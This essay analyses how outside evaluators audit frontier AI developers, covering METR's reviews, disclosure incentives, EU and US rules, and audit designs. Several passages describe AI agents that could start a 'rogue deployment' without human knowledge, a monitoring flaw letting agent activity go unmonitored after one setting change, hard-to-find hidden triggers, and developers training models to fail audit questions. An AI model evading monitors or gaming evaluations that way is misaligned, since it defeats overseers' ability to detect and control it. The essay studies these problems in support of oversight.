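OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

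OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under these terms, what evaluators discover by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and they must submit any publication for written approval. A model counts as unreleased if it has not been released by the time the evaluator wants to publish, so if OpenAI decided that a model was too dangerous to release, an evaluator's findings about it would stay confidential. One of the excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

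A statement that the developer's review changed nothing important helps readers only with published reports, because they would have no reason to know about a report that the developer blocked.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Some decline, and METR takes no money for this work. It does accept free access and tokens from developers, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. Donors seem able to cover its other costs, since METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

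Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR has no paying customers to lose, but a developer can still refuse it access next time. No one else can provide access to that developer's unreleased models.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and asks METR to review the argument and the redactions. The first, a 2025 pilot, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR then asked for more evidence and received some in writing and some in conversation. METR (2025) found that, on balance, the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions, but acknowledged that its own practices at the time wouldn't have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

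METR's review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, was more systematic. Anthropic again provided the unredacted text, along with a draft review by one of its internal teams, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria and tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers who distrust such evidence can discount those passages.

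Two months later METR published a critical review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, which had again seen non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, but the review is good evidence that an evaluator with privileged access can publish an unwelcome verdict and keep working with the company.

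METR published an original and an updated version of that review, and recommends the original because it covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it (METR 2026). In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions before anyone else saw them. Such revisions probably improve a report, but they hide what the developer first left out. If an auditor keeps only the final version, a developer loses little by starting with a thin draft and adding only what the auditor asks for.

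### A pilot that companies could leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR sent each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

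METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the breadth of the work and the depth of access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

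Companies in METR's pilot had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had under OpenAI's contract for a single model. But a company could leave the pilot for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public that the company had left.

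The disclosure game suggests what such an exit does. Suppose 100 developers have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and METR can take on 50 of them. Outsiders don't know which 50. Each participant learns its own margin from METR's private report, then decides whether to stay.

This is the problem of a developer that may have nothing to show. With p at 0.5, the formula gives a disclosure threshold of about 0.41. About 21 participants leave and 29 stay. Outsiders see 71 absent developers and estimate a margin of 0.41 for each. That estimate is too low for the 50 that never took part, which average 0.5, and far too high for the 21 that left, which average about 0.21. Anyone who generalised from the 29 that stayed would put the industry's average margin at 0.71.

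If METR published the names of all 50 companies at the start, outsiders would know that any company missing from the report had withdrawn, and withdrawing would look bad enough that no company would gain by it. Publishing only the number would help less, but readers would still know how many had withdrawn. The report's executive summary names the four companies that took part without giving the number that started, so readers can't tell from it whether any withdrew.

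METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to offer the exit. The game suggests why the offer would help to secure participation. A developer that has been invited but doesn't yet know what METR will find can expect an estimate of 0.59 on average if it joins, because it can leave when the findings are bad, and 0.41 if it declines. If exits were public and outsiders read nothing into a refusal to join, it could expect 0.5 either way, and the staff time alone might be enough to make it decline.

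With silent exits, the public learns the margins of 29 developers from the pilot. With public exits, it might learn the margins of all 50, or of none if every company refused to take part. METR's choice of silent exits is easy to defend for a first attempt, but the case for it weakens once companies want credit for taking part or a regulator requires participation.

Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

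METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR's judgement can rely on that statement, but they can infer much less from the lack of criticism of a particular company. Anonymity makes bad findings less damaging to disclose, so the public learns about more of them, but not which companies they concern.

### Working inside the companies

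In 2026 evaluators also began to work on the developers' premises. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. METR says an Anthropic employee initiated the project. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks doing similar work on OpenAI's system.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written after the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text points out. METR now usually handles redactions with a statement like this, which gives readers the evaluator's opinion of material they can't see.

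NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms for the METR team that Anthropic admitted in October. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and those on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio is on that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

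Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. The companies still choose who evaluates them.

The best view so far of what a developer tells an evaluator but not the public comes from a separate project that Anthropic and METR had arranged earlier in the year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over roughly 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

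METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Including the latest internal models raises one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at public models could still make a case that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump.

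The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than leaving the redactions unmarked, because readers can see how much of the case they are missing and roughly where.

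Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same. Unlike METR, the public hasn't read the evidence and has to guess which motive is the real one. METR said that people must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

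Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, had made a broader objection in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can certify books against well-known rules, but other researchers can't correct an evaluator's method without seeing what it was applied to.

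METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration under way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

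Anthropic's public statement that its speed-up was less than 2 was true on its own central estimate, but vague. A trusting reader might have guessed 1.5. Grossman's buyers, who take a claim of at least six apples to mean exactly six, would have come closer. They would infer a speed-up just below 2, because a company with a speed-up of 1.5 would have given a limit lower than 2. This inference assumes that Anthropic wanted the figure to look small. The company may have had mixed feelings, because a stock market flotation was approaching and investors might welcome faster progress.

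### Why OpenAI disclosed bad news about Astra

Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attack, the highest in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI said in a post called *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's disclosures contrast with the basic disclosure game, in which the developers with the most dangerous models stay silent.

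One explanation is that buyers were part of the audience, as in the two-audience model. The access restrictions are some evidence against this, because OpenAI gave up sales to most customers who might have wanted Astra's cyber capabilities. They don't rule it out, because a company can impress investors with a capability it hardly sells, and restricting a product to a few users can make it seem more valuable.

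OpenAI may also have expected the finding to become public. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, and the July attack had drawn attention to what OpenAI's agents could do. If outside testers were likely to discover Astra's abilities, hiding them would have helped the company little and could have harmed it badly.

A third possibility is that OpenAI made the disclosure because of an earlier commitment. Its framework sets out levels in advance, and a company that restricts a product has to give some reason. OpenAI would then have decided to take precautions first and made the disclosure as a result. Or its staff may simply have thought that the public ought to know, which would lead to the same two statements.

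The timing and wording of the first statement are weak evidence that the company was following a precautionary rule. A company that feared discovery could have waited until it was sure, and one that wanted to advertise would have preferred a more definite claim than "cannot rule out." But companies also like to prepare the public for a difficult announcement, which could equally explain the statement.

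Anthropic's August risk report included two disclosures that the company is very unlikely to have made to increase sales. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described the filter lapse as the most serious disclosure in the report. Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating instead, which shows how most readers can miss a public finding in a long document.

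Disclosing that its filters had been off would not help Anthropic win customers, so the disclosure suggests that developers sometimes publish bad news without a commercial motive. Anthropic could still have disclosed it because it expected the problem to be discovered, since SecureBio had reviewed part of its previous risk report and Anthropic could foresee another review. The Astra case alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be a dangerous ability with no commercial use, at a company that no outsider was about to inspect. If developers announced such findings as early as OpenAI announced Astra's, sales and fear of discovery would be poor explanations.

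### The findings that nobody outside has seen

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they publish, found that only 4 of 13 companies both evaluated risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release. Some of the other nine may have privately shared results with an outside evaluator. Others may have run no tests, finished them late or withheld the results.

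The disclosure game can't much narrow the estimate of how many companies are withholding results. If disclosure were free and doubt about who had results were the only obstacle to unravelling, a rate of 4 in 13 would imply that about seven companies had results and three of those were withholding them. If all 13 had results and the cost of disclosure were the only obstacle, nine would be withholding them. If the other nine had never run a test, none would be withholding any. The same published score fits all three cases, so it can't measure concealment.

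METR's record is also biased because it mostly covers published projects with companies that agreed to cooperate. A company that expected to look bad had less reason to agree. The pilot let participants withdraw without the public knowing, and OpenAI's contracts allow it to refuse publication. Each of these factors makes the developers in the record look more open than developers in general.

The main gap in the record is any finding that a developer successfully hid from its evaluator. If developers told evaluators about ten serious findings in a year, the published reports could read the same whether the developers had eleven such findings or a hundred. Even METR's comparison of Anthropic's two August reports covers only what the company had written down and agreed to show.

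METR's remark that Anthropic declined to provide some information is useful because readers would otherwise have missed the gap. Evaluators could routinely publish how many requests they made to each developer, how many the developer refused, and what kind of information they asked for.

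## Audit rules in force and proposed

The companies that showed METR their internal records in 2026 did so voluntarily. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers to disclose some of what they know. Most of these laws rely on developers' own assessments (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), but Illinois has added an audit by an independent third party.

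### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and to test the models itself. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can comply with the Act. In the United States, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that three state laws share a template, in which a large developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, then reports on its new models and on serious incidents.

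| Rule | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Who appoints the auditor | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | Whatever the Commission requests to judge compliance | The Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, including tests by outside evaluators | Past results, where appropriate | The developer | None of its own | 2025 |
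| California SB 53 | Set by the developer's own framework | Summaries of risk assessments | No audit required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Set by the developer's own framework | Summaries of risk assessments | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Set by the developer's own framework | Summaries of risk assessments and audit results | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

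PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports the EU's maximum fine, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the fines and dates for Illinois.

The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed a further, voluntary accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. Because there is no penalty for hiding a finding, the honesty condition holds only if the auditor checks everything and never misses a hidden finding.

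### Laws that cover only existing results

Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the default interval as three months. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, so this duty alone could encourage developers to avoid assessing the risk. A developer must follow the testing plan in its published framework, which limits the problem, but it writes that plan itself and can keep it undemanding.

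The state also can't tell from a summary whether the developer ran tests that it left out. If the summary describes three cyber tests, the developer may have run only those three, or it may have run thirty.

Appendix 3.5 of the EU's Code requires companies that have signed it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In their January paper on access, Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring companies to give evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, and to hand over past results, test sets and training data where appropriate. If the developer decides what is appropriate, it could withhold an embarrassing result from an earlier version by arguing that the result has no bearing on the new one.

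The EU and California also differ on models a company never sells. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission may therefore have trouble applying the Act to a dangerous model that only the developer's staff use, although the company could hardly claim the exclusion for a model it also sells. California's law explicitly covers internal use, but the state receives only a summary.

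### What the European Commission can demand

Until 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office could only engage with companies informally. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can now compel them to cooperate, starting with requests for documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. It can request documents that companies already have to draw up, as well as "any additional information" needed to assess compliance, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 91*.

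The European Commission's *Article 91* page says that a request must specify the information it seeks. A developer's silence is therefore much easier to interpret than in California, because leaving a specific question unanswered risks a fine. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could request a numbered list of every dangerous-capability test that a developer has run on a model, including abandoned tests. The list would serve much the same purpose as a test register, although the developer would compile it after seeing the results.

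If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the Commission can test the model itself. Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* says it can also do so to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing. The dialogue should help the office learn what to ask for, but it also gives the company notice that a request may follow.

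The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for these evaluations. It is in force from 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, source code, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

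On paper, this gives the Commission more detection power than any private evaluator has had by contract. But to prove concealment, it would also have to use its power to request the company's records.

In proceedings that may end in a fine, the Commission can also require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a short public description of everything it redacts. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. By contrast, participants in METR's pilot could sometimes remove details without readers knowing.

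None of these rules requires the Commission to carry out a minimum number of evaluations. Its powers will do little to deter concealment if it rarely uses them.

### Whether the fines are large enough

If a hidden finding has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light, the honesty condition requires a penalty of at least four times what the developer would lose by disclosing the finding.

Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which on its own deters concealment only if disclosure would cost the developer $250,000 or less, about seven minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, enough to deter concealment if disclosure would cost up to $150 million, just under three days of revenue. A developer that expected a finding to delay a major release by a month might hide it under either law.

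Besides a fine, a company that hid a dangerous result might lose customers and staff, or face lawsuits from people the model harmed. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order a company to keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage. For a company with one main product, such an order could cost far more than the fine.

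The EU's long time limit for fines also helps. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended, and longer if it has started to investigate. If a hidden finding has a 10 per cent chance of coming out each year, perhaps because an employee leaves and talks, it has a 41 per cent chance of coming out within five years.

In the three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). Illinois also requires better internal channels for whistleblowers. If staff trust them, those channels may raise the chance of discovery more than the fine raises the penalty.

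### Auditors that the developer hires

A developer in Illinois must itself hire the third party that audits it each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The same arrangement produced false readings in Gujarat. The law does set rules on access, record keeping and the publication of results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), which should make a careless audit easier to spot. But publication wouldn't reveal a finding that the auditor never saw. The state could copy more of the Gujarat reform by paying a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the work.

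The audit also covers only the developer's compliance with the section of the law that requires a framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could comply fully and still know of a dangerous capability that its auditor had no reason to look for.

MultiState adds that supporters had wanted the two earlier state laws to require audits, but neither law kept the requirement. Illinois developers have until 2028 to find auditors, which leaves about a year and a half from the law's passage to train people for work that few have done.

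The California bill AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Another California bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models under the version introduced in 2025. Developers could use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm, which would give them a reason to seek certification voluntarily. The defence would also make the certificate more valuable to a developer with something to hide, and weaken that developer's reason to warn the auditor by reducing its liability.

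The Commission, by contrast, appoints its own experts, usually after a public call or from a standing list. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience, since METR, Apollo Research and others have agreements with the companies they evaluate. Companies may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

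### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers of an audit report how far its conclusions depend on the company's honesty. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions.

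The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. The audits available now therefore can't rule out that a developer has skilfully hidden a finding. Customers of a model that has passed an AAL-1 audit might not realise this, so the audit report should state the limitation beside its verdict.

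Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and that the supply of auditors could grow at the expense of quality. They suggest a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and audit conclusions that lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If a clearance lapsed whenever a developer substantially changed its model, the developer would have to decide again whether to disclose what it had learned since.

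### Levels of access

In the January paper, Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (ALs) for tests of dangerous capabilities. The table shows what each level includes. The last column is an interpretation based on the disclosure game and is not part of their proposal.

| Level | Access to the model | Information on the developer's own tests | Time | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
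| AL1 | Questions and answers, including versions without safety training | Statements about results, including conflicting ones | At least 20 business days | Close to cheap talk |
| AL2 | Also further training and the probabilities behind each word | Detailed description of the methods behind reported results | At least 20 business days | Partly checkable |
| AL3 | Also a full view of the model's internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Verifiable evidence |

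Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the minimum under the Code and AL2 to the state of the art, though they acknowledge the Code is open to interpretation. Practice has often fallen short of AL1. For example, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

Even AL2 gives auditors little access to the developer's own findings by the standards of the disclosure game. An auditor at that level can train the model further to draw out hidden abilities, but still can't read the internal reports that might show where to look. Reading a report exposes no model weights, so a company that refuses full AL3 because deep access could help someone steal the model might still agree to AL3 for information alone. Charnock and colleagues allow for combining levels in this way, and note that companies could redact hazardous details that aren't central to the results.

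More information is not always useful. An evaluator with one week won't have time to read full transcripts. Some flaws, such as hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find through questions and answers alone, even with complete documentation.

Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks. Evaluators can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and people who test several companies' models may carry know-how from one to another. A model may also change so much during a long evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version the company releases. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces and contracts can handle most of the security risks at AL2. They are less sure about AL3, because no outside evaluator had yet tried full internal access on a proprietary model.

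Developers commit to less than any of these levels in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI commits to it when it is "available and feasible", so a company can keep its commitment without showing an auditor anything.

### Evaluators on the premises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators continuously. He promised them desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

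*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains what such access can add. During the three-week pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's monitoring system misclassify an AI agent's activity, so that it would probably go unmonitored. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Evaluators on the premises can also compare official accounts with what staff tell them, which makes it harder for a company to leave something out. But staff who know that an evaluator can read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

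A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may choose a time when it expects good results. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the developer time to prepare for the visit. Inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and restaurants therefore make unannounced visits. Charnock and colleagues warn that these are hard to organise at an AI company, because evaluators need vetting, supervised devices and access to busy staff.

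A permanent team would avoid most of these difficulties, since its members would already have passes and laptops and could choose each day what to look at. The United States has at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and bank supervisors are continuously present at the largest banks. The paper recommends assessing AI developers continuously too, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Because evaluators could grow too friendly with their hosts, it suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

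This would be expensive. The six-day investigation at OpenAI had started as a two-day visit, and the evaluators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse the records. Developers also worry about legal exposure. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer could face a similar order for an evaluator's report. If assessments stay voluntary, careful companies might take on this risk while others avoid it by refusing to take part, which is a good argument for making the duty apply to all developers.

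The paper proposes the following terms:

- Evaluators get the same access as staff who do similar work, and the developer has to explain any refusal.
- The developer can redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions.
- A named senior employee is responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns go to the board.

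Government could later become a further recipient of serious concerns, but the authors expect companies to resist this while assessments are voluntary.

Amodei's proposal would let a company redact security details, legally privileged material, other parties' confidential information and anything commercially sensitive. The last category is broad and would probably cover much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment. An Anthropic co-founder defended the removal, calling the evidence commercially sensitive.

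The paper also discusses exit clauses. A developer could have the right to block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. This would at least prevent developers from withdrawing unnoticed. The paper favors a guarantee that developers can't block findings at all, which is better for the public if companies will accept it.

### Keeping the auditor's tests private

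An auditor also has information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a conflict over privacy. The auditor needs internal details of the model that the developer wants to keep private. The developer needs to confirm that the auditor is working securely and within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to do that is to watch the auditor work, which reveals the auditor's tests.

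A developer that learns the questions could train a later model to fail them, and the score would be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, even if the auditor ran the test perfectly. Some questions about cyberattacks or biology are also hazardous in themselves.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the gaming of AI audits with the case of Volkswagen, whose cars could recognise an official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own computers. Evaluators normally send their questions through the developer's servers, and they can't easily verify a promise not to record the questions.

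Under EU rules, the Commission may require a company to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's use of a model, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The Commission would still need some way to confirm that the company had done so.

Assessments on a developer's premises could make it easier for the developer to see what the evaluators are testing, because the safeguards that protect its secrets include company laptops, activity logs and checks on everything that leaves the building. An evaluator could use its visit to read records and interview staff, and run its private tests elsewhere. Alternatively, a neutral intermediary could hold the logs and tell the developer only whether the evaluator had kept to the agreed limits. Bucknall and colleagues suggest such an intermediary, but expect developers to be reluctant to give up control.

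There is also a case for openness, because other researchers can't judge a test they can't see. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet the evaluators, and that less sensitive tests could be more public. Developers also know best how to get results from their own models. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond that developers can give evaluators more information about the model without seeing the tests, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the developer knows.

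### Sealed findings

A developer can tell the auditor what it has found before or after the auditor runs its own tests. If it does so before, the auditor can start from the developer's most worrying results and best methods, but an auditor that has read the developer's low score may stop testing once its own score matches. If the auditor tests first, its results are independent, but the developer can wait to see what the auditor missed.

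A developer gains a lot by waiting to see the auditor's results before deciding what to disclose. Suppose the auditor's tests have a 50 per cent chance of uncovering any given finding. A developer that waits can hide everything the auditor missed, which is half of its findings on average. No penalty deters this unless the hidden findings might come out later. If the developer has to decide before seeing the results and the auditor checks everything, a penalty slightly larger than the value of clearance is enough to make it disclose all its findings.

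A two-stage audit could combine early disclosure with independent tests. The design below is inferred from the models and the privacy arguments, not taken from an existing scheme.

1. The developer deposits its list of tests, its results and its logs with an intermediary before the auditor starts. It gives the auditor only what is needed to run the model well, such as instructions and tools.
2. The auditor runs its own private tests and deposits the results with the same intermediary.
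3. The intermediary opens both deposits, and the two sides compare them.
4. The auditor uses the remaining time to follow up on differences, with the developer's methods as well as its own.

Under the Code's minimum of 20 business days, the auditor might spend 12 days on blind tests and 8 on the follow-up.

The comparison would also help estimate the auditor's detection power, the share of serious findings it detects. Suppose the developer deposits 12 serious findings and the auditor independently makes 10, of which 6 are the same. The auditor has found 6 of the developer's 12, so its detection power is about 0.5. If it finds half of everything, its 10 findings suggest a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 different findings, which leaves about 4 that the auditor missed and the developer either missed or withheld. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a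 lake.

This estimate is probably too low, because the developer and the auditor both tend to find the easiest things. A dishonest developer could make it even lower. Suppose there are 20 findings, 10 easy and 10 hard, and the auditor finds 8 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones. If the developer deposits only the easy ones, the auditor will estimate its own detection power at 0.8 and the total at 12 or 13. The only warning would be the 2 findings missing from the deposit, so the auditor should look for them in the developer's records before relying on the estimate.

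If an auditor's score differs from the developer's, the auditor should check the records before making an accusation, because the difference may be due to chance. If the developer deposits a result of 2 successful break-ins in 40 attempts and the auditor gets 9 in 40, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time even under identical conditions. An auditor that compared twenty such tests could expect roughly one false alarm.

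The sealed deposit has other weaknesses. It covers only what the developer knows, so developers might run fewer tests unless the auditor lists the ones every deposit must include. A developer could also leave a finding out of both the deposit and its own records. And 12 days is too long to wait for an urgent finding, such as a model that is already helping attackers, so the rules would have to require immediate disclosure. The auditor would then lose some of the independence that the seal protects.
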